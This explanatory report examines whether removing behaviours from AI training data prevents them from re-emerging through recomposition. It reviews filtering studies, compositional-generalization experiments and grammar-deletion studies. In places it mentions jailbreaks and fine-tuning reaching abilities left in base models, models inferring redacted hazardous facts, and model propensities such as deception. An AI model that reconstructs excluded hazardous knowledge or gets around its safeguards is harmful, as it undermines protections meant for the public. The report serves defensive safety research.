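# Whether excluding behaviours from training data prevents them emerging through recomposition

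## What does it mean to exclude a behaviour, and how could it come back?

Modern AI systems learn their abilities from examples, whereas older programs followed handwritten instructions. A language model learns from text, and a robot may learn from recordings of people carrying out a task. These examples largely determine what a system can do, so a developer who wants it to lack some ability can try removing the relevant examples from the training data before training begins. This is data exclusion, which most researchers call filtering. AI companies use it mainly to keep models from learning things that could help someone build a weapon, and some researchers hope to use it against bad tendencies such as deception.

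However, models can also combine parts of their training data to produce something that was not in it, which is called recomposition. For example, a language model asked for the rules of chess as a limerick will usually write one, whether or not its training text contained such a limerick. Recomposition is not limited to combinations the developer wants, so an excluded behaviour might come back in the same way.

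### Where data enters training

A neural network, the kind of program behind nearly all current AI, consists of simple units joined by connections, each with an adjustable strength called a weight. During training, an algorithm compares the network's output with an example and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers do this in stages.

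Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most data. A language model learns to predict the next token (a word or a fragment of one) in an immense body of text, mostly from the internet, which produces a base model with broad knowledge. Fine-tuning then trains the model further on a smaller set of examples, chosen to improve it in some field or to make it answer in a certain way. A developer can remove examples before either stage, but leaving a subject out of the fine-tuning set does not erase what the model already learned about it in pretraining.

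In reinforcement learning, the developer chooses the tasks and a scoring rule, and the model generates its own training examples by attempting the tasks. The scoring rule rewards or penalises each attempt, and training makes the rewarded kind more likely. An unwanted attempt can therefore be discarded only after the model has made it, and only if a person or a program recognises it as unwanted.

Robots often learn by imitation. *Beyond Mimicry* (Gavenski, Meneguzzi and Rodrigues, 2026) describes behavioural cloning, in which the developer collects demonstrations that pair each situation with the action a teacher took. Training then fits a policy, the program that picks the robot's next action, to those pairs. Excluding an action or task here means leaving out its demonstrations.

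Most work on exclusion concerns pretraining text. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) built a typical filter for *Deep Ignorance*, a study of knowledge related to biological threats. The filter first checks every document against a list of suspicious terms, and about nine in ten pass without further review. The rest go to a classifier, a small model that estimates how likely a document is to contain the unwanted material. The filter drops documents that score above a chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more of the unwanted material but also removes more harmless text. The whole procedure added less than 1% to the computation needed for training. Rathi and Radford (2026) filter on a finer scale in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. They mark single tokens, then either hide them from the model or let it read them as context without learning to predict them.

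Rathi and Radford argue for filtering data before training because later safeguards, such as teaching the finished model to refuse, leave the ability in the base model. Users can still reach it with a jailbreak (a prompt built to defeat the safeguard) or further fine-tuning, and most attempts to remove a single ability from finished weights have failed after a little more training. According to Rathi and Radford, most leading laboratories now do some basic filtering for safety. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes work at Anthropic that used a classifier to remove information about weapons of mass destruction, then trained models from scratch on what was left. OpenAI's documentation for an open model, quoted in Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025), reports filtering "especially around hazardous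 biosecurity knowledge". Stella Biderman, one of O'Brien's co-authors, told Fortune that the companies are "incredibly secretive" about pretraining, so the public evidence comes largely from smaller models that researchers trained themselves.

### Primitives and rules

A primitive is a unit of knowledge or skill that a model learns and can reuse, such as a word meaning, a fact or a grasping motion. Primitives are usually illustrated with a toy language of movement commands. *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (Fu and Liu, 2026) describes a model whose training includes two commands with their correct translations into actions: "jump twice after run" becomes RUN JUMP JUMP, and "run and turn left" becomes RUN LTURN. The model is then tested on "jump twice and turn left", which was missing from training. The right answer, JUMP JUMP LTURN,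 requires only the meanings of "jump", "twice" and "turn left" and the rule that "and" means doing one thing and then the other, all of which the training commands supply.

Success of this sort has the name compositional generalization, and Fu and Liu give it an exact test. Let P be the set of primitives and R the set of rules for joining them. A combination is a pair (p, r), in which p is some selection of primitives and r is the rule that joins them; let C be the set of such combinations. The test then has to meet three conditions:

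P_test ⊆ P_train,  R_test ⊆ R_train,  C_train ∩ C_test = ∅

Every primitive and every rule in the test set also occurs in training, but none of the test combinations do. A model that passes has recombined familiar parts, because it could not have memorised the answers and did not need any unfamiliar parts to reach them.

The commands come from SCAN, a data set that Lake and Baroni (2017) introduced in *Generalization without Systematicity*. Their motivating example was a made-up verb, "to dax". A person who learns what it means to dax understands "dax twice" without having heard the phrase before. SCAN has a vocabulary of only 13 words and 6 actions, but its grammar yields 20,910 commands.

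*Measuring Compositional Generalization* (Keysers et al., 2019) also requires the primitives to appear with similar frequency in training and test, while the combinations differ as much as possible. Otherwise a model might fail only because the test used many words that were rare in training, and the experimenter would mistake this for an inability to combine primitives.

Researchers in this field want models to pass the test, but a developer who has excluded a behaviour wants them to fail. If C_test consists of the excluded behaviours, a flawless filter meets the test's condition that C_train and C_test share no member. Every correct answer is then an excluded behaviour that has come back.

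### Leakage, resupply and recomposition

Excluded behaviour can also return without recombination. The simplest way is leakage, where the filter misses something and the model learns from it. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) explains why this is hard to avoid. Accurate labels are expensive at this scale, so developers fall back on keywords and cheap classifiers, and unwanted passages often sit inside otherwise harmless documents. The paper cites the classifier from *Deep Ignorance*, which catches 98% of the target documents, though 56 of every 100 documents it flags are harmless. The 2% it misses may matter, because larger models tend to learn more from each example. In an early case, OpenAI trained GPT-2 on English documents and then found that it had learned some basic French. Rathi and Radford trace this to stray French phrases quoted in the English text.

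In resupply, the model receives the excluded material after training, either through fine-tuning on the missing documents or in its prompt. Fine-tuning requires access that anyone has once a developer publishes the weights. Putting the documents in the prompt requires very little, and a model with a search tool may find them itself. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use hazardous information when the prompt contained it. For this reason, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of safety methods, counts online retrieval among the limits on what any measure during training can guarantee.

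Recomposition alone limits even perfect filtering in principle, because it needs neither a mistake by the filter nor any later help. A developer would like to claim that if the filter removes every example of a behaviour, the trained model will lack that behaviour. Leakage does not refute this claim, because it means the filter missed some examples. O'Brien and colleagues accordingly treat filter errors as an engineering problem that better classifiers can reduce. Resupply does not refute the claim either, because the model did lack the behaviour when training ended. Keeping the material away from it afterwards is a job for other controls, such as guarding the weights or restricting search. Recomposition, where it occurs, does refute the claim, because the model has the behaviour even though the filter removed every example and nobody supplied any later. A given model may still fail to combine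 the pieces, and how often models succeed has to be tested by experiment.

A developer could respond by excluding the parts of a behaviour as well as the whole, but this can remove a lot of harmless data. Suppose the unwanted behaviour in the toy language SCAN is jumping twice. By a count through SCAN's grammar, 2,765 of the 20,910 commands contain a jumping phrase with "twice" attached. If only those are removed, "jump" and "twice" still appear in many other commands, and a model that has worked out the language will still interpret "jump twice" correctly. Removing every command with the verb "jump" takes out 7,707, more than a third of the language, and most of those are unobjectionable. Developers face the same choice with real subjects, although they have no tidy grammar to count through.

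It can be hard to tell afterwards which route a behaviour took. GPT-2's French at first seemed to have no source in its training data, and only an inspection of the training text showed that it was leakage. Anyone who reports that a behaviour re-emerged by recomposition therefore needs evidence that the training data did not contain it. One route can also lead to another. In reinforcement learning, a model may produce an excluded behaviour once by combining permitted ones. If the scoring rule rewards that attempt, it becomes a training example.

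### Knowledge, skills and propensities

"Behaviour" covers several things that a developer may want to exclude, and they come apart in different ways.

A piece of knowledge is something a model can state or use, such as the result of a particular experiment. The documents that report it are direct evidence, and any other data from which a reader could work it out is indirect evidence. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering suits precise knowledge that comes from a small share of the training documents. In that case there are few documents to find, and the remaining data may not be enough to work out the answer.

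A skill is the ability to do something, such as repair a program or build a tower of blocks. Gavenski and colleagues give the example of a child who watches an adult stack blocks, learns to grasp, lift and place them, and later builds structures that nobody demonstrated. Component skills like these occur in many permitted tasks, so excluding one use of them still leaves the learner with plenty of practice in each.

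A propensity is a tendency to act in a certain way, as opposed to the knowledge or skill needed to do so. A model that can state facts and write fiction already has what it needs to lie, but that doesn't determine whether it will lie when lying would help it. Deleting every example of lying from its training data would not obviously prevent it from doing so. *Building Safer AI from the Ground Up*, a research proposal, presents a more optimistic view. It suggests using existing models to find and rewrite text that shows deception or power-seeking, so that new models never learn either. O'Brien and colleagues doubt that their own success would extend to propensities, since one such as toxicity takes no precise knowledge to exhibit. Bengio and colleagues also think filtering seems to work better on broad domains of knowledge than on narrower behaviours.

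The main benchmark in *Deep Ignorance* consists of multiple-choice questions. A low score is good evidence that a model lacks the knowledge, rather weak evidence about its skill, and almost no evidence about what it would tend to do with the knowledge if it had it.

### Whether a model can do what it never learned

The case for exclusion starts from the intuition that a model is of little use to a bomb-maker if it does not know how to make a bomb. EleutherAI, the non-profit research group behind much of the *Deep Ignorance* work, argues in its summary of the study that even a model whose safeguards have all failed is unlikely to help with something dangerous if it is "entirely ignorant" of the subject.

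The claim that an ignorant model cannot perform the behaviour is hard to dispute as it stands, but it depends on what "ignorant" means. It is close to a truism if the word means that the model has not learned the behaviour by any means, but a substantive claim about how models generalise if it means that the model was given no examples. A filter guarantees only that there were no examples, and the other side disputes that this keeps the model from learning the behaviour in some other way.

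*Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein and colleagues, 2024) warns that a model might piece together a hazardous fact during training even if a developer redacts every statement of it, because descriptions of standard laboratory protocols and other related material remain. The paper calls this inductive out-of-context reasoning, because the model draws on information spread over its training data with none of it in the prompt. In one experiment, a model identified a hidden city after fine-tuning only on its distances from other cities. For imitation learning, Gavenski and colleagues warn that creative recombination risks producing "harmful behaviours never demonstrated". They want safety rules that cover whole spaces of combinations, since checking one recorded movement at a time would miss the effects of combining them.

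Both warnings come with reservations. Treutlein and colleagues found the ability unreliable, especially when smaller models had to learn complex structures. Gavenski and colleagues think today's imitation learners mostly replay what they were shown, so their warning is about the more adaptable agents they want the field to build. Advocates of filtering do not promise that it can't be circumvented. O'Brien and colleagues hypothesise only that harmful behaviour becomes much harder to elicit from a model that could not learn the underlying knowledge in pretraining.

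The difference between them is how much the permitted data still implies and how well a model can infer it. We cannot assume that the permitted data never implies what was removed, because people worked out every existing hazardous technology before any document described it. However, they also had laboratories and years of trial and error, which a model in training does not. The early evidence on whether larger models are better at such inference is mixed. Rathi and Radford tested models of up to 1.8 billion weights and found that filtering medical text had a greater effect on the larger ones. Treutlein and colleagues found that GPT-4 was better than GPT-3.5 at inferring what its training data never stated.

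## When do neural networks recombine what they have learned?

In 1988 Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that neural networks cannot combine known parts systematically, as people do. Later experiments found that the same kind of network can recombine known parts almost perfectly or fail completely, depending on which examples are left out of training. A filter also leaves examples out, so its effect may depend on which combinations remain.

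### Early failures and a partial repair

Lake and Baroni tried several such divisions on SCAN, the toy language of movement commands. They used recurrent networks, an older design that reads a command one word at a time. Trained on a random 80% of the commands, their best network translated 99.8% of the rest correctly. Training on a random 4%, about 840 commands, was enough for about 93%.

They then left commands out systematically. One training set contained "jump" only as a one-word command, but "walk", "run" and "look" in every construction the grammar allows. The best network got 1.2% of the longer jumping commands right. When they repeated the experiment with "turn left", accuracy was 90.3%, probably because the action of turning left still occurred in the translations of many other commands, such as "walk left", whereas the action of jumping occurred only in the translation of "jump".

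Adding a few examples fixed most of this failure. When Lake and Baroni added 8 different longer jumping commands to the training set, accuracy on the rest rose to 38.3%. With 16 it reached 77.8%, and with 32 it reached 88.4%. Thirty-two is about 0.4% of the jumping commands in SCAN, so a filter that caught 99.6% of them could have left enough for the network to get most of the others right. However, the experimenters repeated the jumping examples until they made up a tenth of training, which a developer would have no reason to do. Leakage can thus make recomposition easier, since a model may learn from a few missed examples how an excluded primitive combines with everything else.

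Another test held back every command that takes more than 22 actions to carry out, and there the best network managed only 20.8%.

*Jump to better conclusions* (2018) argues that SCAN does not necessarily measure strong generalization. *Compositionality decomposed* (2019) describes two follow-up studies. Loula and colleagues rearranged only familiar words, as in "jump around right", and found more evidence of systematic behaviour, but still concluded that the networks did not learn compositionally. Dessì and Baroni got better results from convolutional networks, although the remaining errors were not systematic.

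Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, instead changed the training of a small transformer, the design behind most current language models. They gave it a long series of practice rounds in which the meanings of words changed from round to round. Memorising the meanings therefore didn't help, and the network had to infer each one from a few examples and immediately use it in new combinations. On the "jump" test this network had an error rate of 0.22%, against 99.27% for the same design with ordinary training. It still failed every item in the length test. Lake and Baroni conclude that the method works when a new problem resembles the practice rounds, even if the particular answer is new.

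Large language models of the time had similar trouble. In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 to multiply pairs of three-digit numbers. It got 59% right, and its accuracy fell to nearly zero on larger numbers. They also fine-tuned the older GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplications. GPT-3 became almost perfect at the sizes it was trained on but failed beyond them, even when the training examples showed every step. The problems it solved tended to contain partial calculations that also occurred in its training data, which suggests that it was matching memorised pieces and had not learned the general method.

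### A table with one excluded cell

A very small case shows how a model can recombine only halfway. Let the rows stand for one kind of primitive and the columns for another. The training data gives a number for three combinations and omits the fourth:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | 1 | 3 |
| **Row 2** | 4 | excluded |

Suppose first that the model has one weight for each row (R1, R2) and one for each column (C1, C2), and predicts a cell by adding the two that apply. Training gives it three equations:

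R1 + C1 = 1,  R1 + C2 = 3,  R2 + C1 = 4

Adding the last two and subtracting the first gives R2 + C2 = 3 + 4 − 1 = 6. The model therefore has to predict 6 for the excluded cell, whatever the individual weights are. Deleting the example did not prevent this prediction, because the other three examples imply it.

Now give the model an extra weight for each individual cell, so that it can also memorise. It could then fit the three seen cells and predict anything at all for the fourth. Which fit it ends up with depends on how it learns. Gradient descent, the standard training method, reaches the fit with the smallest sum of squared weights if a model of this simple kind starts with all its weights at zero. The reason is that each training example always changes its row weight, its column weight and its cell weight by the same amount. Call the total changes from the three examples u, v and w,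 in the order of the equations above. Then:

R1 = u + v,  R2 = w,  C1 = u + w,  C2 = v

The cell weights are u, v and w for the seen cells and 0 for the excluded one, which no example ever touches. Each seen cell must still come out right, so:

3u + v + w = 1,  u + 3v = 3,  u + 3w = 4

The solution is u = −0.57, v = 1.19 and w = 1.52. For the excluded cell the model predicts R2 + C2 + 0 = 1.52 + 1.19, or about 2.7.

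The purely additive fit is still possible, but its squared weights sum to at least 18.75, compared with 9.1 for this one. Splitting a number across three weights gives a smaller sum of squares than splitting it across two. The cell weights therefore account for part of each value (1.19 of the 3, for example), and that part does not carry over to the excluded cell.

In *When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?*, Lippl and Stachenfeld (2024) prove a general version of this for kernel models. A kernel model computes a fixed set of features from its input and learns only how to weight them. Very wide neural networks behave approximately like kernel models. For inputs with two parts, the prediction on a combination seen in training is f₁ + f₂ + f₁₂, with one term for each part and one for the pair. On an unseen combination, the prediction is only f₁ + f₂. Lippl and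 Stachenfeld call the resulting error a memorization leak.

They also calculate its size for larger tables in which the true answer is a sum and the values average zero. Let p be the number of rows, and of columns, that the training data shows in full. Let S be the share of the model's features that encodes each part on its own. The model's answer for an unseen cell is the true answer multiplied by

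m = pS / (1 + (p − 2)S)

If the features encode only the parts, S is 1/2 and m is 1, so the model recombines perfectly. If row, column and cell features have equal strength, as in the small table, S is 1/3 and the formula reduces to p/(p + 1). The model's answers for excluded combinations then get closer to the true values as more combinations are permitted, from half the true value when p is 1 to three quarters when p is 3 and nine tenths when p is 9.

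Lippl and Stachenfeld found the same distortion in deep networks they trained to add the values of two pictures. Predictions for unseen pairs were too small, but they fell close to a straight line when plotted against the true sums, and they generally improved as the training set grew. Such a network fails a test that requires the exact sum, but anyone who knew the factor by which its predictions were too small could correct them by multiplying.

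The theory also identifies tasks that kernel models cannot generalize on at all. One is inferring that A is equivalent to C from "A is equivalent to B" and "B is equivalent to C". The kernel models in the theory can only judge a new pair by adding a separate value for each item, and no set of values gives the right answer for every new pair. Networks whose features change a lot during training may escape this limit. Lippl and Stachenfeld did not test large language models.

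### Coverage and scale

Which cells remain also matters. Suppose the training data contained only the diagonal of the table, with 1 in the top left and 6 in the bottom right. The additive model could then predict 3 for the top right, or 300, because no example links the first row to anything in the second column. Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, call the missing property connected support, which requires that no group of parts appear only in isolation from the rest. Without it, several rules fit the training data equally well, and neither a larger network nor longer training can determine which is right.

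Scale helps when coverage is good. Redhardt and colleagues trained plain feedforward networks on families of tasks, each built by combining a few modules from a shared stock, and held some combinations back. Performance on the unseen tasks rose with the number of training tasks and with the size of the network, even though larger networks have more room to memorise. The number of training tasks needed grew more slowly than the total number of possible tasks. Redhardt and colleagues prove that a network can represent the general solution with a number of neurons roughly proportional to the number of modules, while memorising every combination takes exponentially more. The general solution therefore becomes the simpler one as the family grows, but they do not prove that training will always find it.

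More data of the same kind does not have this effect. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2025) varied the amount and diversity of data separately in vision models, and found that diversity of combinations drove success. Redhardt and colleagues found that performance did not suffer when a few modules were very common, but dropped noticeably when a few were rare. A partial filter that makes a primitive rare may therefore weaken recomposition even if it can't prevent it.

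Networks that recombine well also tend to represent the parts they combine separately. In Redhardt and colleagues' experiments, a linear readout could recover the modules of a task from the network's internal activity when the network succeeded on new combinations, but did so less well when it failed. They saw a similar but weaker relation in four image generators given prompts such as a panda wearing a Hawaiian shirt, with melons for eyes. Uselis and colleagues found only part of this structure in two widely used vision models, DINO and CLIP, which recombined better than chance but imperfectly.

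Chang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures*, defined coverage in a way that can be computed from a data set. For example, "the river through Paris" and "the river through Rouen" both refer to the Seine. If several questions have the same answers for both phrases in the training examples, a learner can treat the phrases as interchangeable. It can then answer a question about "the river through Rouen" that it has only seen asked about "the river through Paris". A data set's coverage is everything a learner can reach from the examples through such swaps. Chang and colleagues first published this idea as the "coverage principle".

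They tested it on artificial two-step look-ups with 50 symbols. On inputs outside the coverage, a GPT-2 model stayed at chance, about 1 in 50, however long it trained. On inputs inside it, the model learned an unseen combination sooner when more shared contexts supported the swap, and combinations with little support lagged even after long training. The data needed for near-perfect accuracy grew in proportion to the number of symbols raised to the power 2.26. Doubling the symbols therefore took nearly five times as much data, while the number of possible inputs grew eightfold. The exponent stayed about the same from 68 million to 1.5 billion weights, so in this setting a bigger model did not make up for missing coverage.

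In principle, a developer could use this to check, before training, whether a model could derive an excluded item from the permitted data. A negative result would not guarantee that the model can't produce the item. Chang and colleagues filled their look-up tables at random so that swapping was the main way to generalize, but real language has rules that hold across many cases, and a model that learns such a rule can generalize beyond the coverage.

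### Entangled parts, shortcuts and long chains

Neural networks have more difficulty recombining parts that always appear together. Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules*, argue that a model can reproduce a set of standard worked solutions without ever separating their steps, because the examples don't show what each step does. Reinforcement learning can separate the steps. But when the researchers left a skill out of that stage, practising the skill alone did not correct the deficit, and only examples that combined it with other skills did.

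Lake and Baroni's "jump" result fits this, and so does a small translation test in their original paper. A network whose training data included a thousand repetitions of "I am daxy" correctly translated only one of eight simple sentences containing the invented adjective. It got all eight right with "tired", which appeared in 80 constructions in the training data.

Shortcuts can also block recomposition, and a large gap in the training data can create one. In one of Lippl and Stachenfeld's tasks, a context signal determines which of two features decides the answer. When they left out the largest block of combinations, the context signal alone predicted the answer in two thirds of the remaining examples, and deep networks trained on those examples did worse than chance on the missing block. When they left out smaller blocks, the signal was less predictive and the networks did better than chance.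 The effect of an exclusion can therefore depend on its size and shape.

A model can appear to recombine what it has learned when it is using a shortcut. Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, trained small transformers to apply sequences of string operations, such as sorting letters and keeping only vowels. Different sequences often have the same overall effect. Accuracy was about 80% when every test sequence had an equivalent in the training data, and close to zero when none did. They therefore propose counting a sequence as unseen only if its overall effect is also new. By that standard, a developer who removes one procedure from the training data but leaves another with the same result has not excluded the behaviour. If the behaviour reappeared, that would be leakage, even though no training document matched the removed procedure.

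These near-zero scores come from a different kind of task than the one on which Redhardt and colleagues' models succeeded. In Redhardt and colleagues' main task family, each selected module contributes separately to a sum. In Pruthi and colleagues' task, each operation works on the output of the one before, and the models had to give the final result directly. When Pruthi and colleagues trained models to write out every intermediate result, accuracy on new sequences of the same length was nearly perfect, but it fell when operations appeared in positions where they had rarely or never appeared in training.

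Small errors also accumulate over long chains of steps. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it completes a hundred steps without a mistake only about 37% of the time. Dziri and colleagues prove that failure becomes almost certain as chains grow, if wrong steps rarely lead to a right answer by luck. The proof doesn't cover models that check and correct their work.

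Written steps also reduce the training data needed, lowering the exponent from 2.58 to 1.76 in Chang and colleagues' three-step task. The steps helped less when one piece of the input affected the answer by two routes, because the model tended to store a separate version of the intermediate result for each value of that piece.

### What a failed test shows about a larger model

A failed recombination test shows only that one network, with one training set and one way of asking, did not recombine what it had learned. It does not establish that exclusion will hold. In the 2023 "jump" result, a change of training alone turned almost complete failure into almost complete success. Help at test time can also reveal hidden ability. In the original length test, accuracy rose from 20.8% to 60.2% when Lake and Baroni told their best network how long its answer should be.

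Increasing model size alone is a less reliable remedy. Qiu, Shaw and colleagues tested models with up to 540 billion weights on turning sentences into formal queries (*Evaluating the Impact of Model Scale for Compositional Generalization in Semantic Parsing*). According to *A Survey on Compositional Generalization in Applications* (2023), larger fine-tuned models generally did no better than smaller ones, or did worse. Performance did improve with size when models learned from examples in the prompt, but smaller fine-tuned models still beat the larger models that learned this way.

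More recently, Fu and Liu fine-tuned two language models of 7 and 8 billion weights on SCAN. The models scored 18% and 12% on the length test and 78% and 69% on "turn left". These scores are lower than those Lake and Baroni got with tiny recurrent networks, though the comparison is loose, because Lake and Baroni reported the best of 180 designs and showed their networks the "turn left" command unusually often. Still, large size and pretraining on a vast amount of text did not guarantee success. Fu and Liu found that the models tended to fall back on combinations that were frequent in training.

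These results come from particular ways of training models and asking them questions, and they don't establish a limit on what a large model can do. Dziri and colleagues say they lacked the budget to train further, and their multiplication scores are for models from 2023. A failure is most informative about a larger model when we can trace it to the data, as with the diagonal table, where the examples do not determine the answer. Even then, the failure carries over only if the larger model trains on the same data. In practice, developers usually give larger models more data, and a single new document may supply the missing information.

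## What happens when a grammatical pattern is deleted from a language model's training text?

Linguists have tested recomposition by deleting a grammatical pattern from a large body of English text and training a language model from scratch on the rest. They then compare how well it handles the pattern with how well a model trained on the full text does. These are the cleanest tests of data exclusion so far, because the researchers can search the whole training set for missed examples, nobody gives the model the pattern afterwards, and the right answers are known. Most of the models still learned at least part of the deleted pattern, but some learned none of it, depending largely on what else the filter removed.

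### Filtered-corpus training

Abhinav Patil and colleagues introduced the method, called filtered-corpus training, in 2024. *Finding Structure in Language Models*, the doctoral thesis of their co-author Jumelet (2024), describes the study in full.

One of its fifteen filters targets sentences such as "A sketch of lights doesn't appear", where the verb has to agree with "sketch" even though the plural "lights" comes right before it. The filter uses a parser, a program that labels each word's grammatical role, to find and delete sentences whose subject has a phrase like "of lights" attached. This removed 18.5% of all sentences, more than any other filter; the smallest filters removed about 0.01%. The remaining text still shows verbs agreeing with simpler subjects and phrases like "of lights" attached to objects, as in "She drew a sketch of lights". A model that combines the two can get the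 deleted case right.

The training text came from English Wikipedia. The researchers cut the full version and the fifteen filtered versions to 2.4 million sentences each, so that no model had more sentences to learn from. On each version they trained five transformers and five recurrent networks, 160 models in all, with about 67 million weights apiece. The models then judged pairs of sentences from a public test set called BLiMP, such as "A sketch of lights doesn't appear" and "A sketch of lights don't appear". A model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing earns 50%. The effect of a filter is the difference

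Δ = accuracy after filtering − average accuracy after training on the full text

Most of these differences were slightly negative and close to zero, but a few filters, including the one for "a sketch of lights", produced larger ones. The transformers averaged 68.8% and the recurrent networks 66.7% on the pairs that each model's own filter targeted. That gap was not statistically significant, although the transformers were clearly better at predicting ordinary text.

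A difference near zero means little, however, if the model did not learn the pattern from the full text either. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (Dai, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), five transformers trained by the same recipe on unfiltered text scored only 55% on pairs testing sentences like "It's herself who Karen criticized" and 31% on pairs testing questions like "Should I ever join?". Some filters also left much of the pattern in place. The filter for passives deleted "are insulted" and other passives of the verbs in the test, but kept passives of all other verbs.

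### "A beautiful five days"

Misra and Mahowald (2024), in *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, studied a single rare pattern in more depth. English normally puts "a" only before singular nouns, but "a beautiful five days" is correct (though "a five beautiful days" is not). They found 2,448 such phrases in a collection of 100 million words, or about one in every 5,000 utterances. They deleted them all, added other sentences to restore the text to its original length, and trained new models.

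The test was harder than BLiMP's. A model had to rate the correct phrase above four corrupted versions, one with the words in the wrong order and three with a word missing, so random guessing would score 6.25%. Models trained on the full text scored about 70%, and models trained without the pattern scored 47%, about a third lower. Like people, the filtered models also disfavoured phrases such as "a blue five pencils", which violate a finer restriction on the pattern.

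Misra and Mahowald then checked whether a model would learn any word order this well. They replaced the real phrases in the training text with scrambled ones such as "ninety whopping a pages". The resulting models scored 37% on the scrambled order they were trained on and about 43% on the real order, which they had not seen, so the rest of English evidently supports the real order.

To find out which parts of English help a model learn the deleted phrases, the researchers deleted related patterns as well. One deletion removed 62,744 utterances that treat a plural amount as a single thing, such as "a few plums" or "6 months is a long time". The unseen phrases became 36.5% less likely on average. Adjectives also follow "a" or "an" about 14.6 times as often as numbers do, and removing 571,874 utterances, about 5% of the collection, to even this out had a large effect too. Removing the same amount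 of random text did much less harm, and so did removing phrases like "the usual forty dollars fine". When the 2,448 target phrases stayed in the text, deleting the related patterns mattered much less. The phrases and the related patterns can therefore partly replace each other as evidence, and a filter that removes only one leaves the model with the other.

Misra and Mahowald also trained models on only half of the target phrases. The models generally did better on new phrases when that half had more varied words than when it had more repetition. A filter that misses a few very different examples may therefore let a model learn more of the pattern than one that misses the same number of similar examples.

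### Finding the indirect evidence

Misra and Mahowald had to guess which related patterns might matter. Dai and colleagues instead used influence functions to search for the indirect evidence. These functions estimate how a trained model would change if one sentence had been left out of its training text.

The estimate starts from the idea that, when training ends, the pulls of all N training sentences on the model's weights roughly cancel out. Let g be the gradient of the model's error on one sentence, meaning the direction in which a change of weights would raise that error fastest. Let H be a matrix that describes how sharply the average error curves around the final weights. Taking the sentence away upsets the balance and moves the weights by about H⁻¹g/N. Now let f be the model's error on the grammatical test pairs, and q the gradient of f. The change in f is then about

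qᵀH⁻¹g / N

Removing a sentence with a large positive score would make the model worse at the pattern. H is too large to compute exactly for a language model, so Dai and colleagues approximate it. They also rescale the scores so that sentences with unusually large gradients don't dominate.

They applied this to the fifteen patterns from filtered-corpus training. For each one they ranked all the training sentences, set aside those that the original filter would catch, and took the 60,000 most influential of the rest, about 2.5% of the text. They retrained the models without these sentences. For comparison, they retrained other models without 60,000 random sentences of the same length and similar word frequency. Removing the indirect evidence reduced accuracy more than removing random sentences did, for all fifteen patterns and in all five models. The extra loss ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage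 points, with a median of about 12.

The researchers left examples of the pattern itself in the text during this test, and the models still got worse. Five patterns had enough direct examples for the researchers to remove 60,000 of those instead, which harmed the models less than removing the indirect evidence. The comparison is biased towards the indirect evidence, though, because they picked the most influential indirect sentences but drew the direct ones at random. They did not remove both kinds from any one model's training text.

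The influential sentences tended to contain part of the pattern. For the pattern tested by "A lot of patients who can sell some couch didn't investigate themselves", one of the most influential indirect sentences was "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves", which has a subject and a matching "themselves" but no clause between them. Across the eleven patterns where Dai and colleagues could measure it, indirect evidence met the filter's structural conditions at a median of 4.7 times the rate of random sentences. Its vocabulary was only slightly closer to that of the test, so a keyword filter would miss most of it.

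Removing one pattern's indirect evidence lowered accuracy on the other patterns by a median of only 0.3 points. In principle, a developer could weaken one ability this way with little effect on related ones. But the method requires a model that has already learned the ability, because the scores come from that model's behaviour. It is also expensive. Dai and colleagues trained 270 models to check their results.

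### When models fail to fill the gap

Other experiments have found much weaker generalization from indirect evidence. In *Can Language Models Induce Grammatical Knowledge from Indirect Evidence?*, Oba, Oseki and colleagues (2024) added sentences to the training text, whereas other studies had deleted them. The added sentences contained invented words that appeared nowhere else in the 16 million words of Wikipedia text, so the researchers knew every training sentence that used them. Suppose the test is whether the model prefers "wug has devoted herself" to "wug has devoted himself". Direct evidence is the correct sentence. Less direct evidence keeps the structure but changes the other words, as in "wug is painting herself". The most indirect evidence also changes the structure, as in "wug judges her work".

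The models learned all seven tested patterns from direct evidence, though at different speeds. For some patterns, they failed to learn from sentences that had the same pattern but different other words, even when each sentence appeared up to 100 times. They rarely learned anything from sentences with a different structure.

These failures are compatible with Misra and Mahowald's successes. "A beautiful five days" is a new combination of familiar words that each appear in thousands of other training sentences, whereas an invented word is itself new and appears in only a handful of inserted sentences. Lake and Baroni's translation network had the same trouble with "daxy", which it had seen in only one construction. Oba and colleagues also used less text than the deletion studies and caution that their results come from a small-scale setting.

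In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) report the strongest effects of deletion. They used far more text than the earlier studies, up to 5.6 billion tokens, and deleted four patterns in turn. The table shows accuracy at the largest size, where guessing would score 50%.

| Pattern | What the filter looked for | Full text | Filtered text |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The boy hurt himself" | the reflexive words themselves | 75.0% | 49.9% |
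| "I'm not playing anymore" | words such as "anymore" and "ever" | 86.0% | 54.0% |
| "Which girls ran?" | the grammatical construction | 58.7% | 44.5% |
| "There are few cars" | the grammatical construction | 98.1% | 91.3% |

Accuracy fell to about chance or below for three of the four patterns, but the first two rows are not clear successes for data exclusion, because the filter removed much more than a pattern. The researchers had tried narrower filters, but these missed too much, so they deleted every sentence that contained one of the words. The filtered model was therefore trained on almost no examples of "himself" or "anymore" in any context. This corresponds to deleting every SCAN command with the verb "jump", and a model can't recombine a primitive it never learned.

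The 14-point drop in the third row is harder to explain away, because the filter targeted the construction and left its words in the text. But the full model was not much better than chance, and Sindlinger and colleagues trained only one model for each condition, so some of the drop may be luck.

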